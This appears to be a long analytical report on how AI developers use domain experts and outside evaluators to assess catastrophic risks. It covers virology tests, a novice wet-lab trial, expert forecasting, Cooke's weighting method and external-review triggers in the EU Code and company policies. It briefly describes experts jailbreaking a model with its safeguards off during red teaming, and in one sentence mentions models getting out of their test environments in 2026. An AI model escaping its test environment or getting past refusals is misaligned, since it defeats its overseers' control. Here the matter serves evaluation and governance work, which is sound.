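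The proposed pilot would consist of at least 22 audits at one developer, without binding consequences. Two auditors would work on it full-time for about three months. The developer's staff would spend around 150 hours on it, not counting the time needed to prepare the auditors and give them access. This is little time for a company with thousands of employees.

One criterion for the pilot's success is that the two auditors, grading separately, agree on at least 90% of their ratings for each topic. Two auditors who each passed 95% of topics at random would agree about 90% of the time by chance, so the pilot should also report agreement beyond chance. Bodkin and colleagues also admit that if the auditors found no gaps, this could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the audits were too weak to show otherwise. The pilot could include a few volunteers who answer questions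 about code they have never read, without the auditors knowing who they are, and if the auditors pass them, the audits don't work.

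## What domain experts add and how reliable their judgement is

Developers rely on domain experts for four kinds of work: building risk models, probing a model by hand, writing and marking tests, and estimating how likely a harm is. A company can check whether an engineer sorts test runs correctly by comparing her answers with other people's, but it is much harder to check a virologist's claim that a model would help someone make a weapon, because nobody can look up the right answer. Researchers have often measured how well experts estimate quantities, and the results have been disappointing. There is less evidence on the rest of their work.

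### Building risk models

An expert can tell a developer which steps an attack requires and which of them stop most people. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes a project in which biosecurity experts began by working out what information is dangerous, how an attacker would combine it, and how accurate the model would have to be. These details greatly affect an attacker's chance of success. If an attack needs ten correct pieces of information and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, an attacker who can't spot errors gets all ten about 35% of the time. At 70% accuracy, the figure is below 3%. It takes someone who knows the field to judge whether the attack needs ten pieces or three, and whether the attacker would notice a mistake.

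Experts also know the past cases. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* reports that several people who work on biological risk point to Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 13 people with sarin gas in Tokyo in 1995. The cult also tried to use anthrax and botulinum toxin but failed, despite having money and trained scientists. Somebody who has studied those failures will ask whether a model could have helped the cult avoid them, which is a better question than whether it can provide a recipe.

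There is little evidence on whether experts' risk models are right. Steph Guerra of RAND, a US think tank, told the Irish Times that biology can't be tested from end to end, because nobody can let a test subject build a weapon. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that a claim about AI and biological risk needs both a sound threat model and a robust way to test it, and judged much of the research at the time speculative or methodologically immature. Analysts can interview more specialists, as *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* did, but agreement among specialists doesn't test whether a risk model is right. Researchers can test single steps, such as whether beginners can grow cells.

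### Probing a model by hand

In the 2023 project, Anthropic and its experts spent more than 150 hours over six months trying to get harmful biological information out of a model. The experts used a special interface without the public product's monitoring and enforcement tools, and learned to jailbreak the model themselves. They found that it sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level, though not often in most areas, and that larger models were more capable. Anthropic concluded that the models probably gave wrongdoers a small but growing amount of help, which could become a real danger within two to three years. It also found that changes to training and classifiers reduced the harmful answers.

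Anthropic drew two practical lessons that still seem right. The first is that experts in a given harm need to work with language model specialists on the model for 100 hours or more, because a virologist, for example, doesn't know at first how to get past a refusal. The second is that the company should turn what the experts learn into automated tests, which it can repeat on the next model without another 150 hours of their time.

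The project shows that experts can find worrying answers, but not how much their expertise added, because Anthropic's account doesn't compare them with other testers. Anthropic also kept the details secret, for good reasons. A skilled jailbreaker who knew no biology might have extracted the same answers without realising which ones mattered, and a program could have tried thousands of prompts overnight. The experts' advantage is probably more in recognising a dangerous answer than in obtaining it. A developer could test this by giving virologists, general red-teamers and an automated attacker the same model for the same number of hours, then having other virologists rate the answers without knowing who obtained them.

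When experts find nothing, the result is even harder to interpret because, as CSET notes, red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that none does. If experts make 150 independent attempts and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 2%. CSET also calls the method highly subjective, because a company's choice of testers reflects its predictions about what could go wrong.

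### The Virology Capabilities Test

Virologists' best-known contribution to AI testing is the Virology Capabilities Test. They wrote and reviewed its questions, which cover laboratory methods and failed experiments and exclude explicitly hazardous material. Many questions include a picture. The version published in 2025 had 322 questions. Each lists several statements, and the person or model must select all the true ones and no others. Virologists who answered questions in their own specialities, with internet access, averaged about 22%. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44% and did better than 94% of them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 279 questions, 172 of which need images, and gives an expert score of 21.1% on those that don't.

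The virologists' score of 22% reflects strict marking, because a question counts as right only if every statement in it is judged correctly. If a question has six statements, a virologist who judges each one correctly 78% of the time gets the whole question right only about 22% of the time (0.78⁶). Someone who is right about 87% of the statements scores about 43%. The model's score was twice the virologists', but its individual judgements may have been only moderately better.

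The test is fairly good evidence that specialists are worth having as question writers, because it covers practical laboratory knowledge and a generalist could hardly have written it. The virologists who took the test were just as useful, since without their scores a developer might have mistaken a model's 44% for a failure. Leading models have since moved further ahead of the virologists.

### What beginners did in a laboratory

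A high score on this test means that a model can answer a virologist's question, but not necessarily that it can help a beginner make a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that investigated this. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off, and the other 76 could use only the internet.

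For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory for four hours a day. They received goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The core sequence had three tasks: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Staff measured results such as the number of living cells without knowing which group each sample came from, so success didn't depend on an expert's opinion.

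Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core sequence (5.2%), against five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

Models that beat virologists on a test probably helped beginners so little for several reasons. The test's questions are in technical language, and a virologist has already chosen the relevant details. A beginner may not know which details matter, and 40% of those with AI models never uploaded a picture for analysis. Beginners are also bad at spotting wrong answers. In the DNA task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials, which an experienced biologist would have been much more likely to catch. Some of the work is also physical, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

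These losses multiply. For example, suppose a beginner describes a problem well enough half the time, the model then gives the right answer 44% of the time, and the beginner carries out the advice properly half the time. Only 11% of the problems would then be solved.

The trial was too small to rule out uplift, with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three-quarters. The group with AI did better at growing cells (69% against 55%), though this could be chance. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached each of 21 of them. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times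 as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial is also out of date. It used models from mid-2025, such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and newer models may well make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

The trial's results also differed from what the experts had expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks proved much harder than their expert consultation and pilot tests had suggested, so the trial ended up too small. Growing cells, however, was much easier than expected. It supposedly depends on skills learned from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. A risk model that assumed that cell culture would stop amateurs would therefore have been wrong.

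### Whether respected experts estimate better

Many of the numbers in a risk model are estimates, and developers naturally ask the most distinguished experts for them. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested whether such experts give better estimates. The study ran six workshops with 123 experts in fields such as public health, biosecurity and ecology. Participants introduced themselves, rated how well they and the others would do, and then privately answered five to ten factual questions. For each question they gave a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contained the truth. They then saw everyone's answers, discussed the differences and privately answered again.

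The experts' ratings of themselves agreed closely with their colleagues' ratings of them (a correlation of 0.85), and more experienced people got higher ratings. But the ratings hardly predicted accuracy. None of the 12 correlations between ratings and accuracy (one for each round of each workshop) was statistically significant, and in some workshops the higher-rated experts did slightly worse.

This doesn't quite show that status is worthless, because the workshops had only 13 to 25 people each, so only a strong relationship would have been significant. A rough pooling of the six workshops gives a correlation of about 0.2 between status and accuracy in both rounds, which is weak but in the expected direction. Almost everyone also had relevant training, so the study compares experts with each other, not with the public. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*,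 a study of 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef, had similar results. Title, age and employer made no clear difference, although people who had published at least one report or paper were somewhat better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence more closely matched how often they were right.

Discussion helped much more than status. Average accuracy improved in all six workshops after participants compared answers, and the group's average answer was usually at least as accurate as that of its best-regarded member. Burgman and colleagues compared that member's answer before the discussion with the group's average after it, which favours the group. Even so, a developer would probably get a better estimate by asking several less famous virologists and having them discuss their answers than by paying one famous virologist.

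### Forecasts of biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, used the laboratory trial to test forecasters. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

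| Median forecast of the share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Whole sample | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew most about the work, but their forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it was to learn. They mainly misjudged how well beginners would do, with or without AI. Their median forecasts imply that AI would raise the success rate by about a third, while the superforecasters' imply that AI would double it, so the virologists were arguably no worse than the superforecasters at predicting the uplift itself.

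The difference between the groups may partly be luck. The virologists' forecasts did not differ significantly from everyone else's at the usual 5% level, and one trial is a small test of judgement. Parry and colleagues call the result noisy and draw no firm conclusion from it, although they think the order of the groups is robust.

Experts have also underestimated AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters predicted when AI would match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most said after 2030. When the institute and SecureBio checked in April 2025, o3 had already done it. Experts seem to be bad at judging how far success at one task carries over to another, since they expected too little of models on a written test and, in the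 later survey, too much of beginners using them in a laboratory.

The same 46 experts estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the virology test. AI had in fact done so, which arguably makes their current estimate 1.5%. Parry and colleagues surveyed their forecasters after the o3 result and got a median of 0.3% for a similar event in 2028. The people and the exact question were different, so this doesn't prove inconsistency, but it suggests that a company shouldn't assume in its risk model that the risk is five times higher if a model passes this test just because a panel once said so.

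These figures are hard to check against events, because the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% if the yearly risk is 0.3% and still 86% if it is 1.5%. Forecasters also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. The middle half of the forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

Experts' comparisons may be more useful than their absolute figures. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's study thought the risk would rise to 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus. The median expert also thought it would fall back to 0.4% if companies protected their models against jailbreaking and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. An expert who always guesses too high will inflate both numbers, but the ratio between them might still be about right.

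### Cooke's classical model

If status is a poor guide, a company can test its experts and give more weight to those who do well. The best-known way to do this is the classical model, which Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s. Analysts have since applied it to subjects from radioactive fallout to melting ice sheets. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes the method in detail.

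Experts answer the questions the company needs answered, along with calibration questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the calibration questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, the expert gives three numbers, chosen so that the true value has a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest. These numbers create four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the true values over many questions should fall into them about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

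The calibration score measures how far the expert's results are from this pattern. For *M* questions, let *sₖ* be the share of true values that fell into interval *k*, and *pₖ* the share that should have. The analyst calculates

*D* = 2*M* × Σ *sₖ* ln(*sₖ* / *pₖ*)

and looks up the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *D* at least this large, using the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. That chance is the score. A score near 1 is excellent, and analysts often treat anything below 0.05 as poor.

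Calibration alone would reward an expert who gave hugely wide ranges, so the model also scores informativeness. If *rₖ* is the fraction of the whole plausible range that interval *k* covers, the information score for one question is

Σ *pₖ* ln(*pₖ* / *rₖ*)

and the analyst averages this over all the questions. Narrower ranges generally score higher. Each expert's weight is proportional to calibration × information, and experts below a chosen calibration cut-off get no weight at all.

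In an invented example, two virologists answer ten questions about percentages from unpublished laboratory records. Virologist A is cautious and typically gives answers like 20%, 50% and 80%, while Virologist B is confident and gives answers like 40%, 50% and 60%. To keep the arithmetic short, assume all ten of each virologist's answers are as informative as these.

| | Expected | Virologist A | Virologist B |
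|---|---|---|---|
| True values below the range | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| In the lower part of the range | 4.5 | 4 | 3 |
| In the upper part of the range | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Above the range | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| *D* | | 0.89 | 10.6 |
| Calibration score | | 0.83 | 0.014 |
| Information score | | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Calibration × information | | 0.19 | 0.016 |
| Weight | | 92% | 8% |

B's answers are five times as informative as A's, but half of the true values fell outside B's ranges, which should have contained nine out of ten. A therefore gets nearly all the weight, and would get all of it with a cut-off of 0.05.

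Now the company asks A and B how likely it is that more than a tenth of beginners would succeed at some task. A says 20% and B says 2%. Weighting their answers gives about 19%, while a simple average gives 11%.

These weights are sensitive to small changes. If one of the three true values above B's range had been slightly lower and fallen inside it, B's calibration score would have been 0.10 instead of 0.014. B's weight would have risen from 8% to 38%, and the company's answer would have dropped from 19% to 13%. Hanea and Nane also describe two experts with identical ranges, one of whom guessed four of the ten values exactly right. That expert scored only 0.39, while the other scored 0.83, because of how the intervals count exact guesses. They advise against reading much into differences between good scores, and recommend at least 15 calibration questions instead of the eight to ten originally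 advised.

### Whether the weights beat a simple average

Cooke and Louis Goossens compared the method with simple averaging in 45 studies, and it scored higher in 44. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains why this result isn't conclusive. Cooke and Goossens judged the combinations by the same score that sets the weights, on the same questions, so the comparison doesn't show whether the method would do better on new questions.

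A fairer test sets the weights on some of the calibration questions and scores the combined answers on the others. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) did this for 33 studies, setting the weights on 80% of the questions and averaging over every possible split. The weighted combination beat the simple average in 26 of the 33. If there were no real difference between them, a result this good would happen about once in a thousand times. But the weighted combination's overall score was only about 1.4 times that of the simple average, compared with 3.4 times when the same questions were used for both steps.

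Others had found less benefit from weighting experts by their performance. According to Colson and Cooke, Robert Clemen tested this on 14 studies by removing one question at a time, and performance weights did better than equal weights in nine, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng did the same with 40 studies and found no significant difference. In *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), Williams, Wilson and Wilson also cite work in which equal weights did about as well or only slightly worse.

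Cooke replies that removing one question at a time is biased against the weights, and his example is convincing. One expert says that a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight. But if the analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the combined forecast gives heads a 68% chance. The analyst then tests that forecast on the removed tail. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so the weights always favour the expert who thought the removed result less likely. Colson and Cooke also report large discrepancies between Lin and Cheng's figures and those from the standard software.

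Their own test has weaknesses too. Cooke invented the method, and the test still uses his score. In a typical study with ten questions, the test scores each combination on only two of them. More importantly, the weighted combination won because its ranges were narrower. On new questions its information score was about twice that of the simple average, but its calibration was about a quarter worse, and the test multiplies the two scores, which put it ahead. Someone deciding whether to release a dangerous model might reasonably care more about whether the range contains the truth than about how narrow it is, and would then prefer the simple average.

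*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) used a different score in a simulation and also favoured weighting. Eight simulated experts answered 20 calibration questions and then 40 new ones. Plain performance weights reduced the error on the new questions by 13–19% compared with equal weights. But the optimised version, which picks the cut-off that gives the combination the best score, gave almost all the weight to one or two experts and gained little or nothing. Simulated experts are tidier than real ones, but it makes sense that relying on one or two people loses the benefit of a panel.

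That benefit is much less controversial than the weights. In older studies collected at Delft University of Technology, Hanea and Nane found that 73% of 322 individual experts had calibration scores below 0.05, mostly a sign of overconfidence. Only about 7% of the combined answers, including both simple and weighted averages, scored that low. Training doesn't reliably fix overconfidence. In *Attribution of country level foodborne disease to food group and food types*, a study of three African countries, every expert scored below 0.05 despite training sessions, while the weighted combinations scored above that threshold.

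AI developers have difficulty finding good calibration questions. Public-health researchers in the United States wrote 14 from unpublished data (*Attribution of Illnesses Transmitted by Food and Water to Comprehensive Transmission Pathways*), and a developer could write its own from the results of its laboratory studies before announcing them. FRI has done something similar. When Parry and colleagues ranked their forecasters on 12 questions about the laboratory trial, the top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. Those 15 put the risk of a major outbreak at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole sample.

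It isn't clear that the lower figure is better. People who predict a laboratory trial well may have no special insight into terrorists or epidemics, and Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that skill at one type of task carries over to another. Performance weights seem worthwhile when a company has 15 or more calibration questions that closely resemble what it wants to know, such as how many beginners would complete a given procedure. No such questions exist for the probability of an epidemic, so the company should probably let several experts discuss it, take a simple average of their private answers, and show its executives the full range.

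## When outside expertise is needed

Outside experts cost money, slow a release and learn secrets, and even good ones are often wrong. A developer should engage one when doing so is likely to improve a decision enough to outweigh these drawbacks. The usual reason is that the developer's own team lacks knowledge, time or independence.

### Gaps in knowledge or time

The clearest reason to bring in an outside expert is that the team lacks a skill. The hypothetical company whose virologist had never grown a virus needed someone who had, and a laboratory technician could have marked its 100 answers in a week or two.

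A risk can also be new to the whole organisation. Suppose a company has only sold a chatbot and now wants its model to operate laboratory robots. Its biologists have thought about people who misuse written advice, but not about people who send a robot instructions from another country. When a risk is new, the company needs an outsider to help list the questions before anyone tries to answer them, whereas a company that is only missing a skill already knows what to look for.

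Governments keep some knowledge secret, and a retired weapons designer may not be free to confirm a model's answer, so the company has to work with a public body that holds the information. The American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested a Claude model before its release, and the American institute shared the results in November 2024. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* quotes Anthropic as saying that independent testing matters "especially to understand how models may impact national security".

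A company may have competent staff but too few of them. If 1,200 answers must each be marked twice, and the company's two biologists can each mark 40 a day, the marking will take 30 working days. If the launch is 15 working days away, the company needs two more markers or a later launch date. Adding markers is probably the safest use of outsiders, because the staff know the job and can check the newcomers' work.

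### Conflicts, disputes and incidents

If the head of evaluations gets a bonus when the model ships, her report of "no concern" may be honest, but nobody else can tell whether the bonus influenced it. More training would not solve this, so the company needs an evaluation from someone who gains nothing from the launch.

An internal disagreement can also justify bringing in an outside expert. Suppose two virologists still disagree about how to mark 15 of a model's answers after discussing them, and those 15 determine whether its score exceeds a limit. If their manager decides, seniority or the launch date may influence the decision. It is better to have an outside virologist mark the 15 answers without knowing who took which side.

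After an incident, the team's own work may be in question. When a model gets out of its test environment, as several did in 2026, the engineers who built the environment have to help the investigators because they know best how it works, but they shouldn't decide what went wrong.

### The triggers in the EU Code

Appendix 3.5 of the Code, by Samwald and colleagues, sets the firmest requirement for outside expertise. Whenever signatories carry out a full risk assessment, they must also have qualified independent external evaluators test the model for each of the risks, unless one of two exemptions applies.

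One exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. To use it, the company has to satisfy three conditions:

- It foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible errors and small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially.

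The reference model must have been on the market before the Code came out, or have passed a full assessment that the company reported to the AI Office. The company also has to know the model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The exemption applies to each risk separately, so a new model that is better at programming but no more capable in biology might not need the outside biology test but still need one for cyberattacks.

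This is sensible for minor updates, which would otherwise use up the time of the few good evaluators. But the company itself decides what it foresees and knows, and it runs the benchmarks. Suppose the reference model scored 40% and the new one could score 50%, but a software fault cuts off some of its runs and it scores 39%. The company concludes that the new model is no more capable and skips the outside test, which might have uncovered the fault. Signatories have to allow a wide safety margin for measurement errors, but it is hard to choose the right margin for an error that nobody has noticed.

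The other exemption applies when the company has looked for qualified evaluators early and failed to appoint any. Samwald and colleagues give a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a suitable search. They also consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, so a company that searches first and tests afterwards needs about eight weeks. If it starts a month before launch, a delay or an exemption is likely. The appendix doesn't define a reasonable fee either, so a company could advertise terms that no good evaluator would accept. It would still have to justify the exemption in its Model Report and count the missing outside test as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

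After a model's release, signatories also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, under Measure 3.5, to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. The exemption for similarly safe models applies here too.

The Code is much weaker on security. Under point 1 of Appendix 4.5, signatories obtain independent validation of their defences only if their own expertise is inadequate. Another point in the same appendix has companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, however good the internal team is. But those outsiders can attack only the parts of the system that the public can reach, so they will learn very little about whether an employee could steal the model weights.

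### Teams that don't know what they are missing

The security trigger relies on a team to admit that it lacks expertise, but a team needs some expertise to notice the lack. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested students on logic, grammar and humour. Those in the bottom quarter scored at about the 12th percentile on average but guessed that they were at about the 62nd. Critics have argued that part of this gap is a statistical artefact, since people with the lowest scores have little room to underestimate themselves. Whatever the cause, a team that overestimates its expertise may not ask for outside help.

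If companies get an outside review only when they ask for one, reviews will miss the inadequate security teams that think they are adequate. As an invented example, suppose that 30 of 100 companies have inadequate teams, and that 10 of those realise it and ask for a review. Suppose also that seven of the 70 companies with adequate teams ask for one out of caution. There will be 17 reviews, and 20 inadequate teams will get none. Reviewing every company once every two years would take 50 reviews a year and reach all 30 inadequate teams.

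It would be better to use triggers that somebody outside the team can check, so that nobody has to admit incompetence before the search for an outsider starts. The search would start if nobody on the team had done the task before under observation, if the risk was new to the company's risk register, if a specialist post had been empty for three months, or if two markers had disagreed on more than a tenth of the answers.

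Even these questions don't help with a task that nobody has thought of. To find such tasks cheaply, the company can pay an outside specialist for half a day to read the task list and point out what is missing. This discloses much less about the company's systems to the specialist than a full review does, and the company can repeat it every year.

### What developers' frameworks require

Under Anthropic's latest policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), internal experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and they "usually" also seek comments from trusted outsiders with relevant expertise. In the 2025 edition, Anthropic committed more firmly to consulting outside experts while developing and conducting assessments.

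A full outside review is compulsory when the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled for reasons that plausibly include automated research. A model that could help an amateur make a known biological weapon, but couldn't replace Anthropic's researchers, would not trigger a compulsory review under this policy.

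Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, but any one of the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can make the judgement about omissions. The Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and elects some of the company's directors. Since April 2026 it has also been able to request an outside review, and it has to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's history of the policy (2026). The Trust's power to request a review is the best trigger in the document because it doesn't depend on management's willingness to ask. But the trustees learn about the risks largely from Anthropic's briefings, so they could easily miss what management misses.

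The reviewers also get the report late, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. They receive it within a week of its submission to the board and the Trust and have 30 days to comment, by which time the company may have acted on its conclusions. Anthropic plans to work towards finishing outside reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report, and describes the practice as an experiment. About once a year, it also commissions a third party to check whether staff followed the main procedures, but this check does not cover whether they reached the right answer.

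In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi criticized the first edition of version 3 because Anthropic can change its contents at any time, so the policy ultimately rests on trust. The objection is fair, although the board must approve changes and Anthropic must publish them.

Anthropic uses outside experts more than its policy requires, so it could drop much of this work without breaching that policy. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 Risk Report, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, and METR has reviewed several earlier reports. Anthropic also signed the voluntary White House Accord, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)).

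The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the company even more discretion. OpenAI arranges outside tests of capabilities or safeguards if it judges that a release warrants them and suitable testers are available. Its Safety Advisory Group may also ask for independent expert opinions. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework doesn't appear to specify any case in which the company must use outsiders either.

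| Source | When outsiders must take part | Who judges whether this applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Appendix 3.5 | Every full risk assessment, unless an exemption applies | The company, which justifies exemptions to the AI Office |
| EU Code, Appendix 4.5, point 1 | When internal security expertise is inadequate | The company |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | When a report covers a highly capable model and omits a great deal | Anthropic, with the Trust able to judge the omissions |
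| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | When the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests a review | The Trust |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | No fixed case | OpenAI |

### How auditors decide to use a specialist

Financial auditors have a more complete procedure because they face this problem constantly. An auditor checking an oil company's accounts can't tell how much oil is in the ground, yet the accounts may depend heavily on an estimate of it. The international standard ISA 620 covers auditors' use of experts in fields other than accounting and auditing, whether those experts work for the audit firm or outside it.

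Under ISA 620, auditors start from the evidence they need and ask whether they can get it without an expert. They consider how complex and important the matter is, how likely a serious misstatement is, what other evidence exists, and whether the client has already used its own expert. If an oil company commissioned an estimate of its reserves, for example, the auditor may want a geologist who doesn't work for the company.

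AI developers could copy this last step directly. For example, if a product team hires a biosecurity consultancy and passes its reassuring report to the chief risk officer, the officer should treat the report as the product team's evidence and ask whether the risk staff need their own expert.

An auditor who decides to use an expert must assess the expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity. The auditor must also understand enough of the field to set the scope of the work and judge whether the result is adequate. To judge this, the auditor checks whether the findings are reasonable and fit the other evidence, and examines the assumptions, methods and data behind them. The auditor remains solely responsible for the audit opinion, even when it relies on the expert's work.

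Under AS 2101, a planning standard from the American audit regulator PCAOB, the auditor first decides whether the audit needs specialised skill. A separate standard, AS 1210, applies only to specialists the auditor engages from outside. It has the auditor assess the specialist's credentials, professional standing and experience in the particular type of work. The auditor needs stronger evidence of ability when the specialist's work is more important or the risk of misstatement is higher.

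AS 1210 also treats a specialist's lack of skill differently from a lack of objectivity. An auditor shouldn't use a specialist who lacks the necessary skill. If a skilled specialist has ties to the client, the auditor can engage someone else or do more work to test the specialist's data, assumptions and methods. The distinction is useful in AI, where many of the best people have worked for a developer. A company can partly make up for an expert's conflict of interest by checking the work more closely, but closer checking won't make an incompetent expert's work reliable evidence.

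### What has to stay inside

Nuclear operators rely heavily on contractors. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance on contractors and "intelligent customer" capability covers the knowledge that operators must keep for themselves. An intelligent customer knows what it needs and why, can specify and supervise the work, and can review the result technically before accepting it. An operator that hires a contractor to analyse a reactor's safety is still responsible for the reactor.

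The capability has to belong to the organisation. An operator that relies on one engineer to understand every contractor's report will stop being an intelligent customer if she leaves.

Staff don't have to be able to do the contractor's job. In the invented company, no employee needs to know how to grow viruses, but someone has to know that marking the answers takes laboratory experience, ask for that experience in the brief, notice if the marks look strange, and explain the result to the person who decides on the release. One biologist with a broad background and a deputy who could take over might be enough.

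Both professions therefore expect a buyer to have some expertise before buying more, which is difficult when the risk is new to the company. The company can bring in two experts who don't work together, one to help write the brief and judge the result, and the other to do the work. This costs more, and the two may share the assumptions of their field, but with only one expert the company has to accept whatever that person says. If the risk looks likely to return with every new model, the company should start hiring its own experts.

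### A decision procedure

These rules fit into seven steps. The chief risk officer's staff should carry them out using facts from the evaluation or security team, because that team is badly placed to judge the gaps in its own expertise.

1. Write down the judgement that somebody has to make and the decision that depends on it. If no plausible answer would change the decision, and no rule demands the work, stop.
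2. Check whether the EU Code, the company's own framework or a contract already requires an outsider. If so, the remaining steps only settle what kind.
3. Name an employee who can make the judgement and give the evidence. A name without evidence counts as a gap.
4. Check that this person has enough time and may lawfully see the necessary information.
5. Ask whether the person, or anyone above them who could influence the answer, gains from a particular result or helped to cause the problem. If so, the company needs someone independent, however good its staff are.
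6. Name the employees who will write the brief and judge the work. If nobody can, get separate advice on the brief first.
7. Compare the expected benefit with the cost, including delay and the risk of disclosure. Skip this step when a rule requires the outsider.

The invented company wants to know whether its new model could help a group build a nuclear weapon. Appendix 3.5 very probably applies, because the answer could stop the release and the model is better at physics than its predecessor. The company employs a reactor engineer, but she or he has never worked on weapons and isn't allowed to see classified designs. The company therefore needs help from a government body such as the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which has worked with Anthropic on nuclear risks.

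Samwald and colleagues mention "proxy evaluations for classified materials" as one possible method. A proxy uses an unclassified problem that calls for similar skills, and government specialists could help choose one. The reactor engineer would write the brief and ask the specialists which version of the model they tested, how hard they tried and what result would have worried them. If they answer only "no concern", she should at least be able to say which questions that answer covers. A government that hopes to use the model itself has some stake in the result, which is a reason to have a non-government evaluator test the parts that aren't secret.

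**A review of model-weight security.** The company's 12 security engineers believe that an outside thief could not copy the weights. Under point 1 of Appendix 4.5, the company can declare their expertise adequate and do nothing more. But at step 3 the engineers can't point to any exercise in which skilled attackers tried and failed, and at step 5 they are judging defences they designed. The company should bring in outside penetration testers. Its own engineers can write the testers' brief, and only they can make the repairs.

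Disclosure matters most in this case, because outsiders who do a useful review learn the best way to steal the company's main asset. The company can limit the danger by having reviewers work on its premises, using its equipment, and try to steal a dummy file the same size as the real one. Anthropic's 2024 security plan combined outside penetration testers with an in-house team, which seems right.

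**A statistical dispute.** The model attempts each of 50 hacking tasks ten times and succeeds in 100 of the 500 attempts, or 20%. The company requires the upper end of the 95% confidence interval to stay below 25%. One analyst treats the attempts as 500 independent results and gets an interval from 16.5% to 23.5%, so the model passes. Another objects that attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

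The second analyst is right in principle, and the effect can be large. If *m* is the number of attempts per task and *ρ* the correlation between attempts at the same task, the results are worth only as much as

500 / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent attempts. With a correlation of 0.5, that is about 91 attempts. The interval widens to between 12% and 28%, and the model fails. The decision changes once the correlation exceeds about 0.11.

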